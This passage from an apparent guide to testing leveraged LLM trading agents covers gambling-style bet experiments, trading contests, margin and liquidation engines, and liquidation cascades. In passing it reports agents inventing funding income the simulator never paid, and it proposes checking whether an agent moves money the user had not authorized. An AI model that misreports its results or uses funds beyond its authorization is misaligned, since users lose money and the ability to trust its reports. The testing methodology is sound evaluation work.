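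With fixed bets, the models went bankrupt in 0 to 3.1 percent of games. When they chose their own bets, every model went bankrupt more often, in 5 to 72 percent of games. LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, had the highest rate, rising from 0.4 percent with fixed bets to 72.3 percent.

Lee and colleagues measured a model's reaction to a loss by the share of its balance that it bet next. After one loss, this share rose by an average of 58 percent when models chose their bets and by 10 percent when they could not. The 10 percent is just arithmetic, since a 10-dollar bet is a larger share of 90 dollars than of 100. The 58 percent overstates how much the bets grew. A model that bets 20 dollars out of 100, loses, and then bets 25 out of 80 has raised its share by 56 percent but its bet by only 5 dollars. The 58 percent is also higher because cases where the share fell after a loss were counted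 as zero.

#### Separating the choice from the size of the bet

Models that could choose their bets could also make much larger ones, and that alone could explain the bankruptcies. So Lee and colleagues ran a second comparison, with three of the models, that gave both groups the same maximum bet. One group had to bet the maximum every time, and the other could bet less. The group with the choice still went bankrupt more often, by 7 to 45 percentage points depending on the maximum.

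Surprisingly, letting a model bet less can be riskier, because it may play for longer. A model forced to bet 70 of its 100 dollars tends to quit early, while one that can bet 15 or 20 keeps playing a losing game. In one set of runs, GPT-4o-mini bet an average of 15 to 20 dollars, even though it could bet up to 70, and lost its money over 17 to 20 rounds.

The final experiment gave LLaMA-3.1-8B one additional freedom at a time:

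| What the model may choose | Bankruptcy |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing: every bet is $70 | 2% |
| One bet size at the start, up to $70 | 5% |
| A new bet size each round, up to $70 | 85% |
| A new bet size each round, up to the starting $100 | 80% |

Almost the whole increase came from letting the model choose again each round. This freedom had a much smaller effect on Gemma-2-9B, another small model, whose bankruptcies rose from 1 to 15 percent in a separate comparison. Part of the gap arises because the models often didn't bet at all when bets were fixed. In that comparison, LLaMA placed a bet in only 56 of 100 fixed-bet games, and Gemma in 21. When LLaMA could choose, it typically played about 16 rounds.

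These results are relevant to trading agents because they choose again on every pass through their loop. But a slot machine offers no good bets, while a trading agent may have a sensible reason to stay in the market after a loss. The experiments are therefore more useful as evidence that the freedom to choose again needs testing than as an estimate of how often a trading agent will go broke.

#### Goals the model sets for itself

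In another game, the models could take a safe exit or choose among three losing gambles with different amounts of risk. When prompts asked the model to set its own target for the balance, the bankruptcy rate rose from about 19 to 36 percent, and the models chose the riskiest gamble more often. Telling a model to maximize its reward made no difference.

The targets were poor stopping rules because the models kept raising them during play. This happened in 25 to 37 percent of games, counting only targets that a model stated outright. Many users would think it prudent to tell a trading agent to set a profit goal and stop when it gets there. A tester should check that the agent does stop, or have the software block new trades once it reaches the target.

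#### Newer models

All six models in these experiments are old or small by the standards of late 2026. *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) also lets a model choose its slot-machine bets, but it uses GPT-4.1, which is from the same generation. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of fixed and freely chosen bets for a current leading model.

The closest newer evidence comes from sports betting. In *KellyBench*, Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026) had five leading models of early 2026 bet through a simulated season of English Premier League football, with real bookmakers' odds and a balance that carried over between matchdays. Each model played the season five times. Only three of the 25 runs made a profit, and six lost everything.

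The benchmark takes its name from the Kelly criterion, a formula for how much to bet when the odds are in the bettor's favor. If a bet wins with probability p and pays r dollars of profit per dollar staked, the formula says to stake the fraction

f = (rp − (1 − p)) / r

of the balance. For an even-money bet (r = 1) that wins 55 percent of the time, f is 10 percent. After 100 such bets with 55 wins, a balance of 10,000 dollars grows to about 16,500. A bettor who believes the probability is 65 percent will stake 30 percent each time and, with the same 55 wins, end up with about 2,000. Both bettors had an advantage on every single bet, and the second lost 80 percent of the money by betting too much.

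Nearly every model discussed Kelly betting in its reasoning. In nine of the 25 runs the agent still used no principled rule for its stakes, and in seven it wrote code for the formula but never called it when betting. In one run, Kimi K2.5 had a correct function but didn't use it, and ended by accidentally staking 98 percent of its balance on Burnley against Luton. On the paper's scale, where each run starts with 100,000 pounds, that bet was about 114,000 pounds, so the agent was up roughly 16 percent just before placing it.

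The two strongest models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, did not go broke in any run. In one run, Opus reduced its stakes after a series of losses. In another, GPT-5.4 concluded that it had no advantage and bet pennies for the rest of the season. This is the opposite of chasing losses, and it suggests that LLaMA's 85 percent is a poor guide to current models. But Grady and colleagues had no group with fixed stakes, and every agent had to place at least one bet per matchday, so their results can't settle whether newer models take more risk when they can choose their stakes.

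#### A fleet that kept its stakes steady

A second company, Hygentra AI, which sells trading agents, studied its own and found no increase in risk after losses. In *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026) examined 2,627 positions that four agents closed between February and August 2026. About 18 percent of the positions involved real orders on Hyperliquid, and the rest were simulated at live prices. Each agent declared a stop when it opened a position, and 97.5 percent of the gross loss stayed within the declared stops.

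The model chose the stop, but separate software carried it out, so the result is partly a test of that software. The software failed between 13 and 25 August, when a configuration setting disabled its stops and targets. The figures are also returns per trade, which can't show whether an account would have survived the trades in sequence.

Naja and colleagues saw discipline in the agents' declared risk, which stayed broadly stable in calm and volatile months. Barton and colleagues consider much the same trait a defect in DXAP's agents, which also failed to adjust their stops to volatility. A 1 percent stop that is far from the price in a calm market can be within an hour's ordinary movement in a volatile one. Barton and colleagues seem right, at least for an agent meant to manage its own risk. An agent that never changes its stakes will pass a test for loss-chasing but can still be badly exposed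 when volatility rises.

### Alpha Arena

The best-known public test of agents with leverage ran from 18 October to 3 November 2025. Nof1, an AI research company, gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade perpetual futures in six cryptocurrencies on Hyperliquid. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, each model received prices, technical indicators and the state of its account every two or three minutes, but no news. For each trade, the model chose the asset, direction, quantity and leverage, set a stop-loss and a profit target, and scored its own confidence.

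In the published example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the total value of its positions to 7.7 times its equity. Its account was worth 10,259 dollars and it already held 12,387 dollars of XRP, a cryptocurrency, when it bought 0.62 bitcoin, worth about 67,000 dollars, at 20x leverage. The liquidation price was 3.8 percent below the purchase price, and the stop-loss was 1.5 percent below. Bitcoin rose, and the position closed at its target about 16 hours later with a profit of roughly 1,800 dollars. If the stop-loss had failed and bitcoin had fallen to the liquidation price, the loss would have been about 2,500 dollars, or a quarter of the account.

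Nof1's rules were partly responsible for such positions. In early trials, fees had eaten up the models' many small gains, so Nof1 introduced leverage, encouraged fewer and larger positions, and tied position size to the model's confidence. Tying size to confidence is risky if confidence doesn't predict trading performance, and Nof1 found that the two appeared unrelated. Qwen3-Max routinely reported the highest confidence and took the largest positions.

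Published accounts of how much GPT-5 lost range from 59 to 72 percent. ShiZhen AI, in *Why GPT‑5 Lost 72% While Chinese AI Models Gained 32%*, gives a loss of 72 percent, but that is a reading from 23 October, with more than a week still to go. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* reports the final balances that Nof1's founder posted, while Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reports final profits and losses, converted to balances here:

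| Model | Final balance, ForkLog | Final balance, Protos |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-Max | $12,231 | $12,232 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | $10,489 | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | $6,919 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | $4,329 |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | $5,469 |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | $3,733 |

The outlets give the same figures for the two winners but different ones for every loser, and the balances for Gemini and Grok look almost swapped. ForkLog reports that the contest's website showed worse figures than the founder's post, which may explain the lower number for GPT-5. It is safe to say that GPT-5 finished last and lost about 60 percent.

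The winners' final balances don't show how much risk they took. DeepSeek had $22,031 after nine days, according to ForkLog's *DeepSeek Surpasses GPT-5 in Cryptocurrency Trading Competition*. It finished the season with $10,489, a 5 percent profit, after a drawdown of at least 52 percent in about a week. In Yu and colleagues' stock benchmark, which used pretend cash, no model's maximum drawdown exceeded 3.5 percent in 50 trading days.

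Alpha Arena can't show every kind of reaction to loss, because its rules did not let a model add to an open position or reduce part of it, and the models were not given their own past decisions. Each model also had only one 17-day run, so most of the ranking could be luck.

A follow-up, season 1.5, ran from 19 November to 3 December 2025 with US stocks. *Emergent Behavior in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*, a student project, describes several versions of the contest. In one, the models had instructions to preserve capital. In another, they could see their rank, and in a third, they had to use leverage of 10 or 20 on every trade. The news site Aigazine reports that xAI's Grok 4.20 won, with gains of 34.6 percent when it could see its rank, 3.7 percent under the cautious instructions and 1.9 percent with forced leverage.

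The sources are thin, and each figure comes from one account over two weeks. Still, the version with forced leverage is the least useful for studying how an agent chooses its stake, despite its name, because the model had no leverage decision to make. The version with ranks has a more worrying design. A contestant who cares only about finishing first has a reason to take large risks, since second place is no better than bankruptcy, and a customer's agent should not have that incentive.

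### Testing one agent with borrowing off and on

A tester can't tell from this evidence how a particular agent will behave with leverage. The easiest way to find out is to run the agent on the same prices with and without borrowing.

The comparison needs three accounts because permission to borrow changes both how much the agent can hold and how much it decides. The first account can't borrow. In the second, the software always sets total notional at, say, three times equity, and the agent chooses only what to trade and when. In the third, the agent can choose any leverage up to three. Comparing the first and third accounts shows what happens when a user switches margin on. Comparing the second and third separates the effect of the agent's choices from the effect of position size, as Lee and colleagues did by matching the maximum bet.

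1. Freeze the model version, prompt, tools and schedule. All three accounts should display the same fields, including equity, buying power and liquidation price, with the last one empty when there is no debt. A sentence that encourages larger trades belongs in every prompt or in none.

2. Choose recorded price paths with at least one price a minute: a calm week, a volatile week, a sharp fall that recovers, and a slow fall that does not. Start each account at the same moment. Barton and colleagues found that moving one agent's schedule by 15 minutes turned a loss of 88 dollars into a gain of 21.

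3. Run every combination several times, and run the cash account twice as often as the others so that it can be compared with itself. In a replay of recorded market situations, Claude Fable 5 changed its choice of trade in 35 percent of cases when Barton and colleagues repeated the same situation, and two Qwen models did so in 90 to 95 percent. Identical prompts on DXAP produced differences of about 3,500 dollars. If the gap between cash and margin is no larger than the gap between two sets of cash runs, the tester has found nothing yet. More repeats make the agent's behavior on a path clearer, but a hundred runs on one crash are still evidence about one crash.

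4. Stage the losses separately. Once two accounts have made different trades, they have different balances, and a later difference in stakes may come from the balance alone. So pause the test at a few points and show the agent the same prices and the same 10,000 dollars of equity with two different histories. In one the account has just fallen from 11,000, and in the other it has just risen from 9,000. If the agent reliably takes a larger position after the fall, it is chasing losses.

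5. If the deployed agent will have automatic stops, include them in all three accounts, then repeat the leveraged runs with the stops disabled.

The tester can then compare stake sizes, reactions to loss and the way each account ended:

| Behavior | What to record | Result that should worry the tester |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignoring volatility | Leverage at each entry, grouped by the previous day's volatility | The same median in every group |
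| Chasing losses | New notional after a staged loss and a staged gain | Consistently more after the loss |
| Defending a losing position | Collateral added after the price has moved against it | Additions that the agent did not plan at entry |
| Ignoring liquidation | Distance to liquidation, divided by a typical one-day move | A distance below two with no reduction in the position |
| Account ending | Liquidation, debt, or equity below the minimum needed to trade | Any of these on a path that the cash account survived |

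The threshold of two daily moves is only a reasonable starting point, about where DXAP's agents stood in the most volatile markets. For the second row, the tester should look at the orders the agent placed, because leverage rises when the price falls, and an agent that does nothing can appear to have raised its stake.

The right response to a bad result depends on which account fails more often. If the second and third accounts fail equally often, the limit of three is too high for this agent's trades, and lowering it should help. If the third fails much more often, the problem is the agent's own sizing, and the broker or the trading software should set the leverage. If the second fails more often, the agent is choosing its leverage well, and fixing it at the maximum would make the agent less safe.

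## Modelling margin calls and liquidation

To run that comparison, the tester needs a margin engine for the two accounts that can borrow. The engine's settings can change the result of the test. For example, if it closes positions too late, an agent that would have lost everything on a real exchange may finish with a profit.

### What the engine does

The engine should run on its own clock, whether or not the agent is doing anything. Each time it runs, it goes through five steps:

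1. Value the position at a reference price. Exchanges usually call this the mark price and combine several prices to get it, so that one odd trade can't trigger a liquidation. The engine then works out equity at that price.
2. Charge the cost of holding the position, which is funding on a perpetual future or interest on a loan.
3. Compare equity with the maintenance margin, a percentage of the position's current notional.
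4. If equity is too low, either call for collateral and start a deadline, or send orders to close some or all of the position.
5. Settle up. Any money left after the sale usually goes back to the trader. If the sale doesn't cover the loss, the engine has to charge the shortfall to somebody.

The second step has to come before the third because a charge can trigger a liquidation. The example account has 10,000 dollars of equity and a 50,000-dollar position. If the maintenance margin is 10 percent, an 11 percent fall in price leaves the account with 4,500 dollars of equity, and it needs 4,450. At a funding rate of 0.01 percent an hour, it will fall below the requirement within twelve hours even if the price doesn't move again.

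### How far the price can fall

Suppose an agent opens a long position, one that gains when the price rises, with leverage L. If the initial notional is 1, the agent's equity is 1/L. When the price falls by a fraction d, the notional shrinks to 1 − d and the equity to 1/L − d. With a maintenance margin of m, the engine steps in when

1/L − d = m(1 − d)

and solving for d gives the fall that triggers liquidation:

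d = (1/L − m) / (1 − m)

At leverage of five, d is 19.7 percent when m is 0.4 percent and 11.1 percent when m is 10 percent. A short position grows as the price moves against it, so the same steps show that it is liquidated after a price rise of (1/L − m) / (1 + m), or 9.1 percent when m is 10 percent. A sandbox that uses the formula for long positions in both directions will liquidate short positions too late.

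Both formulas leave out fees and funding, and apply to a position that has its own collateral. The liquidation formula in Hyperliquid's *Liquidations* gives the same answer for a long position with isolated margin. In the bitcoin trade from Alpha Arena, Claude used leverage of 20 and the liquidation price was 3.8 percent below the purchase price. The formula gives the same figure when m is 1.25 percent, the lowest rate on Hyperliquid.

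### Late liquidation on DXAP

DXAP's paper accounts included liquidation, but Barton and colleagues disclose that the simulator used a placeholder maintenance margin of 0.4 percent, filled orders at the mark price with no slippage, and charged no funding on any of its 14,596 fills. They estimate that it liquidated positions about twice as late as Hyperliquid would have.

The actual delay depends on the asset. Hyperliquid caps leverage at between 3 and 40, depending on the asset, and sets the maintenance margin at half the initial margin required at that cap. For a long position at leverage of five, the formula gives:

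| Rule | Maintenance margin | Fall that triggers liquidation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DXAP's placeholder | 0.4% | 19.7% |
| Hyperliquid, leverage cap of 40 | 1.25% | 19.0% |
| Hyperliquid, leverage cap of 10 | 5% | 15.8% |
| Hyperliquid, leverage cap of 5 | 10% | 11.1% |

"Twice as late" is roughly right for a position at the asset's maximum leverage, where the placeholder allows a fall about 1.7 to 1.8 times as large. The error is small for a position at five times leverage in an asset with a cap of 40. Exchanges tend to set lower caps on smaller and more volatile assets, so the placeholder is probably least accurate where liquidation is most likely.

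Consider a 5,000-dollar position with 1,000 dollars of collateral, in an asset with a cap of five:

| Price fall | Equity | DXAP's simulator | Hyperliquid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | $500 | Position open | Position open |
| 11.1% | $444 | Position open | Tries to sell the whole position; the trader keeps what is left |
| 14.3% | $286 | Position open | If the sale has failed, a liquidator takes the position and the $286 |
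| 19.7% | $16 | Closes the position | Already closed |

If the price falls 15 percent and then recovers, the simulated agent loses nothing, while the real one loses between 556 and 1,000 dollars.

An engine that waits for almost twice the correct price move before liquidating can miss far more than half of the liquidations. In DXAP's most volatile group of positions, a typical one-day move was about 8.6 percent. If price changes were independent and normally distributed, a position held for a day would have roughly a 20 percent chance of touching the 11.1 percent level, but only about a 2 percent chance of touching the 19.7 percent level. Real prices make large jumps more often than a normal distribution predicts, which would narrow the gap, and most DXAP positions lasted only a few hours. Still, the 3.2 percent liquidation rate that Barton and colleagues report is probably too low.

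They advise readers to expect earlier and larger liquidation effects under real margin rules. It is reasonable to expect more liquidations, but each one might cost less. In the example, an agent loses 56 percent of its collateral when Hyperliquid closes it out promptly, but 98 percent in the simulator, which liquidates late. The effect on the fleet's total profit is therefore unclear. Late liquidation can also distort statistics based on closed positions, because some positions that should already count as losses are still open.

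The simulator filled orders at the mark price, which hid another kind of loss. If the forced sale instead happens 3 percent below that price, an agent liquidated at the 11.1 percent level still has about 311 dollars, but one liquidated at 19.7 percent owes about 104 dollars. Without this slippage, both appear to end with money left.

The missing funding matters less for a typical DXAP position. The median holding time in a mid-August sample was about two hours, and at 0.01 percent an hour, two hours of funding on 5,000 dollars costs one dollar. Missing funding matters more for positions held for over a day, which had better returns than those held for under an hour. Some agents also invented funding income that the simulator never paid, so a tester should take every balance from the engine's records.

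### Seconds at an exchange, days at a broker

Hyperliquid updates the mark price about every three seconds, according to its *Robust price indices*. If equity drops below the maintenance margin, Hyperliquid sends a market order to close the position without first issuing a margin call. If equity falls below two-thirds of the maintenance margin before the order succeeds, a fund called the liquidator vault can take over the position and any remaining collateral.

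DXAP's agents ran at intervals of between 15 minutes and 4 hours. The mark price can update about 300 times during even the shortest interval, so the agent will usually learn of a liquidation after it has happened. A test with these rules can show whether the agent chose a sensible position size, placed a stop and left enough distance to liquidation, but not how it would respond to a margin call.

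US margin accounts for stocks have two main sets of rules. The first is the Federal Reserve Board's *Credit by Brokers and Dealers (Regulation T)*, which requires an initial margin of 50 percent for most stocks, so leverage starts at two or less for a position held overnight. If a day's trades leave the account short of this margin, the customer has the one-day settlement cycle plus two business days, currently three business days in total, to deposit more. If the customer doesn't, the broker must sell enough to eliminate the shortfall, unless it is 1,000 dollars or less. A fall in price alone cannot trigger a call under Regulation T.

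Under FINRA's *Interpretations of Rule 4210* (2024), a fall in stock prices can trigger a margin call. The customer must maintain equity of at least 25 percent of the value of stocks held long, normally measured at the previous day's closing price. An account with leverage of two reaches that limit when its stocks fall by one-third. The broker must collect the missing margin as promptly as possible, and within 15 business days.

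| | Hyperliquid perpetual future | US stock margin account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum leverage | 3 to 40, depending on the asset | 2 overnight for most stocks |
| Maintenance margin | 1.25% to 16.7% | At least 25%; the broker may require more |
| Usual price for the check | Mark price, updated about every 3 seconds | Previous close |
| Time to respond | None guaranteed | Up to 15 business days, but the broker may sell at once |
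| Loss beyond the collateral | Falls on the exchange's liquidator or other traders | The customer owes it |

FINRA's *Margin Disclosure Statement*, which brokers must give customers before opening a margin account, warns that the firm can sell a customer's assets without contacting them, even before a deadline it has set. The firm can choose what to sell, and can take assets from the customer's other accounts there. A realistic sandbox therefore needs a second account belonging to the same customer, so that the tester can see whether the broker takes assets from it to cover the agent's losses.

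#### The 2026 intraday rule

The rule that replaced the pattern day trading rules adds a check on borrowing within the day. On any day when a customer makes a trade that uses up margin, the broker must find the largest equity shortfall after any such trade. FINRA lets brokers either monitor this in real time and block orders or make a single calculation for the day.

Suppose an agent with 10,000 dollars buys 50,000 dollars of stock at ten in the morning and sells it all an hour later at the same price. With a 25 percent margin requirement, the position needed 12,500 dollars of equity, so the account had a deficit of 2,500 dollars. A broker that monitors in real time could have blocked the purchase. Another might not discover the deficit until that evening, when the agent holds only cash and appears to have no risk.

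The customer has to cover the deficit as promptly as possible. If the customer makes a practice of not doing so, and a deficit is still unpaid after five business days, the broker must stop the account from increasing its borrowing or short positions for up to 90 days. For this account, deficits below 500 dollars do not count toward such a practice. A sandbox that resets the account each morning will miss this restriction, which could stop a strategy that depends on borrowing even without a large trading loss.

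Until every broker has switched to the new rule, two US brokers may treat the same agent differently. The tester should find out which rules the intended broker uses and whether it blocks orders.

### Staging a margin call

Because a broker may give an agent time to respond, a tester can check whether the agent understands the margin call. Suppose the agent holds 20,000 dollars of stock, with 10,000 dollars of debt, and the stock falls 40 percent to 12,000 dollars. The agent's equity is then 2,000 dollars, below the required 3,000. It can meet the call by depositing 1,000 dollars or selling 4,000 dollars of stock.

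The sale has to be larger because selling stock to repay debt reduces the requirement but leaves equity unchanged. An agent that sells 1,000 dollars of stock has probably confused the two remedies, and its account is still 750 dollars short. The tester should record how much the agent sold, how long it took, and whether it moved money the user had not authorized it to use.

The tester can then vary the margin call. In one run, the agent gets three days to meet it. In another, the broker promises three days but sells after an hour, and the tester checks whether the agent notices the change in its position before trading again. In a third, the price stays the same but the broker raises its own maintenance requirement, which brokers can do without advance written notice. If the requirement rises from 25 to 60 percent, an account with 20,000 dollars of stock and 10,000 dollars of equity is 2,000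 dollars short.

Simulating a failed deposit is also useful. In one of Barton and colleagues' model comparisons, 14.9 percent of tool calls returned an error inside a message that reported success. An agent that reads only the outer message may treat the margin call as met when no money has arrived.

### Choosing the rules

The tester should copy the rules of the venue where the agent will trade, because rules differ even between similar venues. Synthetix, another exchange for perpetual futures, lists a maintenance margin of 0.5 percent for bitcoin and ether, so DXAP's placeholder would have been nearly right there. Rules can also vary within one venue. The markets of trade.xyz run on Hyperliquid's system but, according to its *Liquidation Mechanics*, have no liquidator vault behind them.

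#### Isolated or shared collateral

DXAP's accounts use isolated margin, but the default described in Hyperliquid's *Margining* is cross margin, which shares collateral among positions. Simulating the wrong one can make an agent look safer or more dangerous than it is.

Suppose an agent with 10,000 dollars in its account holds two long positions of 25,000 dollars each, in assets with a maintenance margin of 10 percent. Isolated margin puts 5,000 dollars behind each position, while shared margin puts the whole account behind both. If one asset falls 15 percent and the other stays level, isolated margin leads to a liquidation but shared margin does not, because the account has 6,250 dollars of equity and needs only 4,625. If the first asset falls 25 percent instead, the agent with isolated margin still has its second position and the 5,000 dollars behind it. With shared margin, equity drops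 to 3,750 dollars against a requirement of 4,375, and both positions are subject to liquidation.

Shared margin also lets an agent borrow against unrealized profits. Suppose it has a 50,000-dollar position and 10,000 dollars of equity, and the price rises 10 percent. Its equity is now 15,000 dollars, so at leverage of five it can hold 75,000 dollars. If it buys up to that limit, it will be liquidated when the price falls to 2.2 percent below its original purchase price, rather than 11.1 percent below if it had not added to the position. A sandbox that counts only the original deposit as collateral will not show agents borrowing against gains in this way.

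#### Full or partial closing

When liquidating a position above $100,000, Hyperliquid first tries to sell only 20 percent of it. If a $200,000 position with $20,000 of equity has just reached a 10 percent maintenance margin, selling $40,000 without slippage leaves a $160,000 position with the same equity. The margin rises to 12.5 percent, which puts the account back above the requirement.

The agent can then reduce the position further, hold it, or buy back what the exchange sold. A simulator that always closes the whole position removes that choice. For the next 30 seconds, however, any new liquidation order covers the entire position, so a simulator that keeps selling a fifth at a time liquidates too little.

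#### Price source and frequency

Hyperliquid's mark price is the median of three figures. The first is based on spot prices from several exchanges and a smoothed local adjustment, the second on Hyperliquid's own bids, offers and last trade, and the third on perpetual futures prices elsewhere. If those figures are 100, 92 and 99 dollars, the mark price is 99. A sandbox that uses the last trade price could liquidate an agent at 92 dollars when the exchange would not.

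Smoothing can also delay liquidation. According to trade.xyz's *Mark Price*, each update can move the prices fed into its markets by at most 0.5 percent. A sudden 10 percent fall would therefore take at least 21 updates to pass through.

Venues also differ in how often they check accounts or update prices. Hypercall, an options venue connected to Hyperliquid, checks accounts every five seconds, while Polymarket's *Mark Price* gives an update interval of 200 milliseconds. Checking only when the agent takes a turn is the worst choice for a sandbox, because it misses any fall and recovery between turns. Prices recorded too far apart cause the same error, even if the engine runs constantly.

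#### Fills and debt

A simulation engine can guarantee that forced sales happen at the mark price, or it can let them happen late, at a worse price or only in part. If the engine guarantees the mark price, the simplest improvement is to repeat the test with sales 1, 3 and 5 percent below it. This shows whether the test's conclusion depends on perfect execution, although it does not model how the sale itself moves the market.

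A sandbox should handle debt the way the venue it simulates does. If the 20,000 dollars of stock in the earlier example falls 60 percent overnight, the customer loses the 10,000-dollar deposit and owes the broker another 2,000. On Hyperliquid, the shortfall can pass to the liquidator vault, and in extreme cases the exchange resorts to auto-deleveraging. Marziano, in *Auto reverse-engineering the Hyperliquid risk engine, with some agentic help*, found that the software first compares total shortfalls with a threshold, which was 5 million dollars on the test network but may differ on the live exchange.

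These mistakes often leave recognizable signs in the results:

| Mistake in the sandbox | What the results look like |
| --- | --- |
| One low maintenance margin for every asset | Few liquidations in volatile assets, and almost no collateral left after each one |
| Isolated rules for an account with shared collateral | Many single positions closed, but no sudden loss of the whole account |
| Full closing where the venue closes in parts | The agent never has a reduced position to manage |
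| Last trade used in place of the mark price | Liquidations during brief spikes on one exchange |
| Checks only on the agent's turns | Positions survive falls that should have closed them |
| Forced sales always at the mark price | Debt appears only when the price jumps between checks |
| Balances that stop at zero | Several accounts lose exactly 100 percent |

The last sign is correct for an exchange that absorbs shortfalls, but wrong for a US margin account.

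### Testing the engine

The tester should check the engine before connecting a language model to it. Scripted agents are enough, because the tester can work out by hand what should happen to them. The first four tests use a position opened at 100 dollars, with leverage of five and a maintenance margin of 10 percent.

1. Check both sides of the trigger. A long position should stay open at 88.90 dollars and close at 88.88. A short position should stay open at 109.08 and close at 109.10.

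2. Hold the price still and charge funding. A 50,000-dollar position with 10,000 dollars of equity and hourly funding of 5 dollars should last about 1,000 hours. If it lasts forever, the engine is probably not deducting funding from equity.

3. Drop the price to 85 dollars and return it to 100 between two of the agent's turns. The engine should have closed the position before the agent next looks.

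4. Move the price straight from 100 to 70 dollars. With 10,000 dollars of initial equity, the account should end 5,000 dollars in debt, and the records should show who bears that loss.

5. Raise the maintenance margin while keeping the same trades and prices. No position with isolated margin should last longer than it did before. If one does, the engine has an error in its formula or in the order of its steps.

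6. Fill only half of a forced sale and let the price keep falling. The engine should reduce the position by the amount it sold, check the remainder again, and stop the agent from withdrawing collateral that the position still needs.

7. Reconcile the account after every step. Chistiakov and Yanovich (2026), in *Equal-information evaluation of credit assignment in modular financial reinforcement learning*, give an identity that links the value of completed trades to their prices and fees. Extended to a margin account, the change in equity must equal trading gains minus fees, funding and interest, plus deposits and minus withdrawals. A mismatch means that the engine has created or lost money, but a match doesn't show that the rules are right. An engine with DXAP's 0.4 percent placeholder could pass this test perfectly.

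8. Compare the engine's liquidation prices with those the real venue displays, for several assets, sizes and levels of leverage. Hyperliquid shows an estimate before a trade, so the tester can do much of this without opening a position. Large positions need their own check because some assets have a higher maintenance margin above a certain size.

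## Modelling forced sales that move the market

When a margin engine runs on recorded prices, it can close an agent's position, but the sale doesn't change the prices that follow. In a real market, a large forced sale pushes the price down, and the lower price can trigger liquidations in other accounts. *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues, 2019) describes the market's lack of response to an agent's trades as a key weakness of replaying market data. A simulated market avoids this weakness if its traders react realistically.

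Recorded prices include the effects of past forced sales, so replaying a crash shows a small agent roughly the prices it would have faced. But those prices don't reflect sales by the agent or any copies of it, or any further liquidations that these sales would have caused.

### From one liquidation to the next

Four accounts hold a coin that trades at 100 dollars. They bought at different times and with different leverage, so the exchange liquidates them at different prices. To keep the arithmetic simple, every 1,000 coins sold lowers the price by 1 dollar, and the price does not bounce back.

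| Account | Coins held | Liquidation price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2,000 | $90.00 |
| B | 3,000 | $88.50 |
| C | 2,000 | $86.00 |
| D | 4,000 | $80.00 |

Bad news takes the price down to 90 dollars. The exchange sells A's coins, which lowers the price to 88. That is below B's liquidation price, so the exchange sells B's coins too and the price drops to 85. The exchange then sells C's coins, and the price stops at 83, just above D's liquidation price. The news caused a fall of 10 dollars and the forced sales added 7. In a replay where the price touches 90 and recovers, only A loses its position, so an agent in B's or C's place would pass the test.

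If there are fewer buyers, so that selling 1,000 coins lowers the price by 2 dollars, A's sale takes the price from 90 to 86. That forces B and C to sell at the same time, and their 5,000 coins push the price down to 76. D is then forced to sell, which takes it to 68. Halving the market's depth more than triples the price drop caused by forced sales, from 7 dollars to 22, because the price now falls far enough to force D to sell. A tester who assumes the market is twice as deep as it really is could therefore miss most of the crash.

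Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, summarizes this loop with a ratio, written here as

R = k × F

where k is the fractional price fall caused by each dollar of forced selling, and F is the forced selling, in dollars, that a price fall triggers per unit of fractional fall. R is therefore the new forced selling that each dollar of forced selling causes. If R stays below one, the cascade dies out and an initial sale of V dollars grows to V / (1 − R) in total. It doubles when R is 0.5 and grows tenfold when R is 0.9. In the four-account example, R changes at every step, since A's 2,000 coins led to the sale of 3,000 more, and those led to only 2,000. A simulator that uses one fixed ratio will miss such clusters of accounts.

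### The liquidations of 10 October 2025

The largest real case began when President Trump announced a 100 percent tariff on Chinese imports. Bitcoin fell more than 12 percent and ether more than 15 percent within hours, according to the *TRV Risk Monitor* (2026) from ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator. Some smaller coins fell 40 to 60 percent before partly recovering. Market estimates put the liquidated positions at 19 billion dollars, affecting 1.6 million traders, though some analysts think the true figure was 30 to 40 billion. Outages also prevented some users from closing or hedging their positions.

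Collateral lost value too. Binance, the largest crypto exchange, valued collateral at its own internal prices, and USDe, a token meant to stay near one dollar, fell to 65 cents there. The example account, with 10,000 dollars of collateral, a 50,000-dollar position and a 10 percent maintenance margin, normally faces liquidation after the position loses 11.1 percent of its value. If the collateral is USDe valued at 65 cents, a 3.3 percent loss is enough. A sandbox therefore needs to price the collateral as well as the asset the agent trades.

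Garcia Seuma used Hyperliquid's public trading records to measure R during the crash. It rose from about 0.03 the day before to 0.2 in the first half hour, then fell to 0.14. Given how he measured F, a ratio of 0.2 means forced sales on the order book caused roughly a fifth of the price fall. About 88 percent of the forced selling after the crash began came within 30 minutes. Hyperliquid's liquidator vault absorbed 63 percent of the total without sending it to the order book, including $576 million of the $641 million in the worst minute. A simulator without the vault would probably exaggerate the cascade on Hyperliquid.

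These figures suggest that the cascade on Hyperliquid was far from running out of control, but they are weaker evidence about crypto as a whole. Forced sales at Binance also lower prices at Hyperliquid, and this method counts them as an outside shock, a limit Garcia Seuma acknowledges. One of his supporting estimates is also weaker than it looks. He compares the 644 million dollars sold on the order book in the first half hour with the 733 million sold there overall, and concludes that the initial selling grew by only 14 percent. But he treats all the selling in that half hour as the initial shock, so the estimate would miss a cascade that ended within ten minutes.

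The size of a price fall is a poor guide to the amount of forced selling. EconoTimes' *Crypto Exchanges Liquidate $3.74 Billion in Fifth-Largest Event on Record* (2026) reports that bitcoin fell 14 percent in the 24 hours to the morning of 5 December 2026. Bitcoin fell by a similar amount in October 2025, but exchanges liquidated only about a fifth as much in December 2026. The December fall was part of a longer decline, which Berkowitz's *Crypto collapse wipes out $200 billion in a day* (2026) puts at 61,243 dollars on 1 December to 43,303 on 5 December. Both liquidation totals are rough, and the large falls in smaller coins explain some of the difference, but the amount of leverage in the market probably also mattered.

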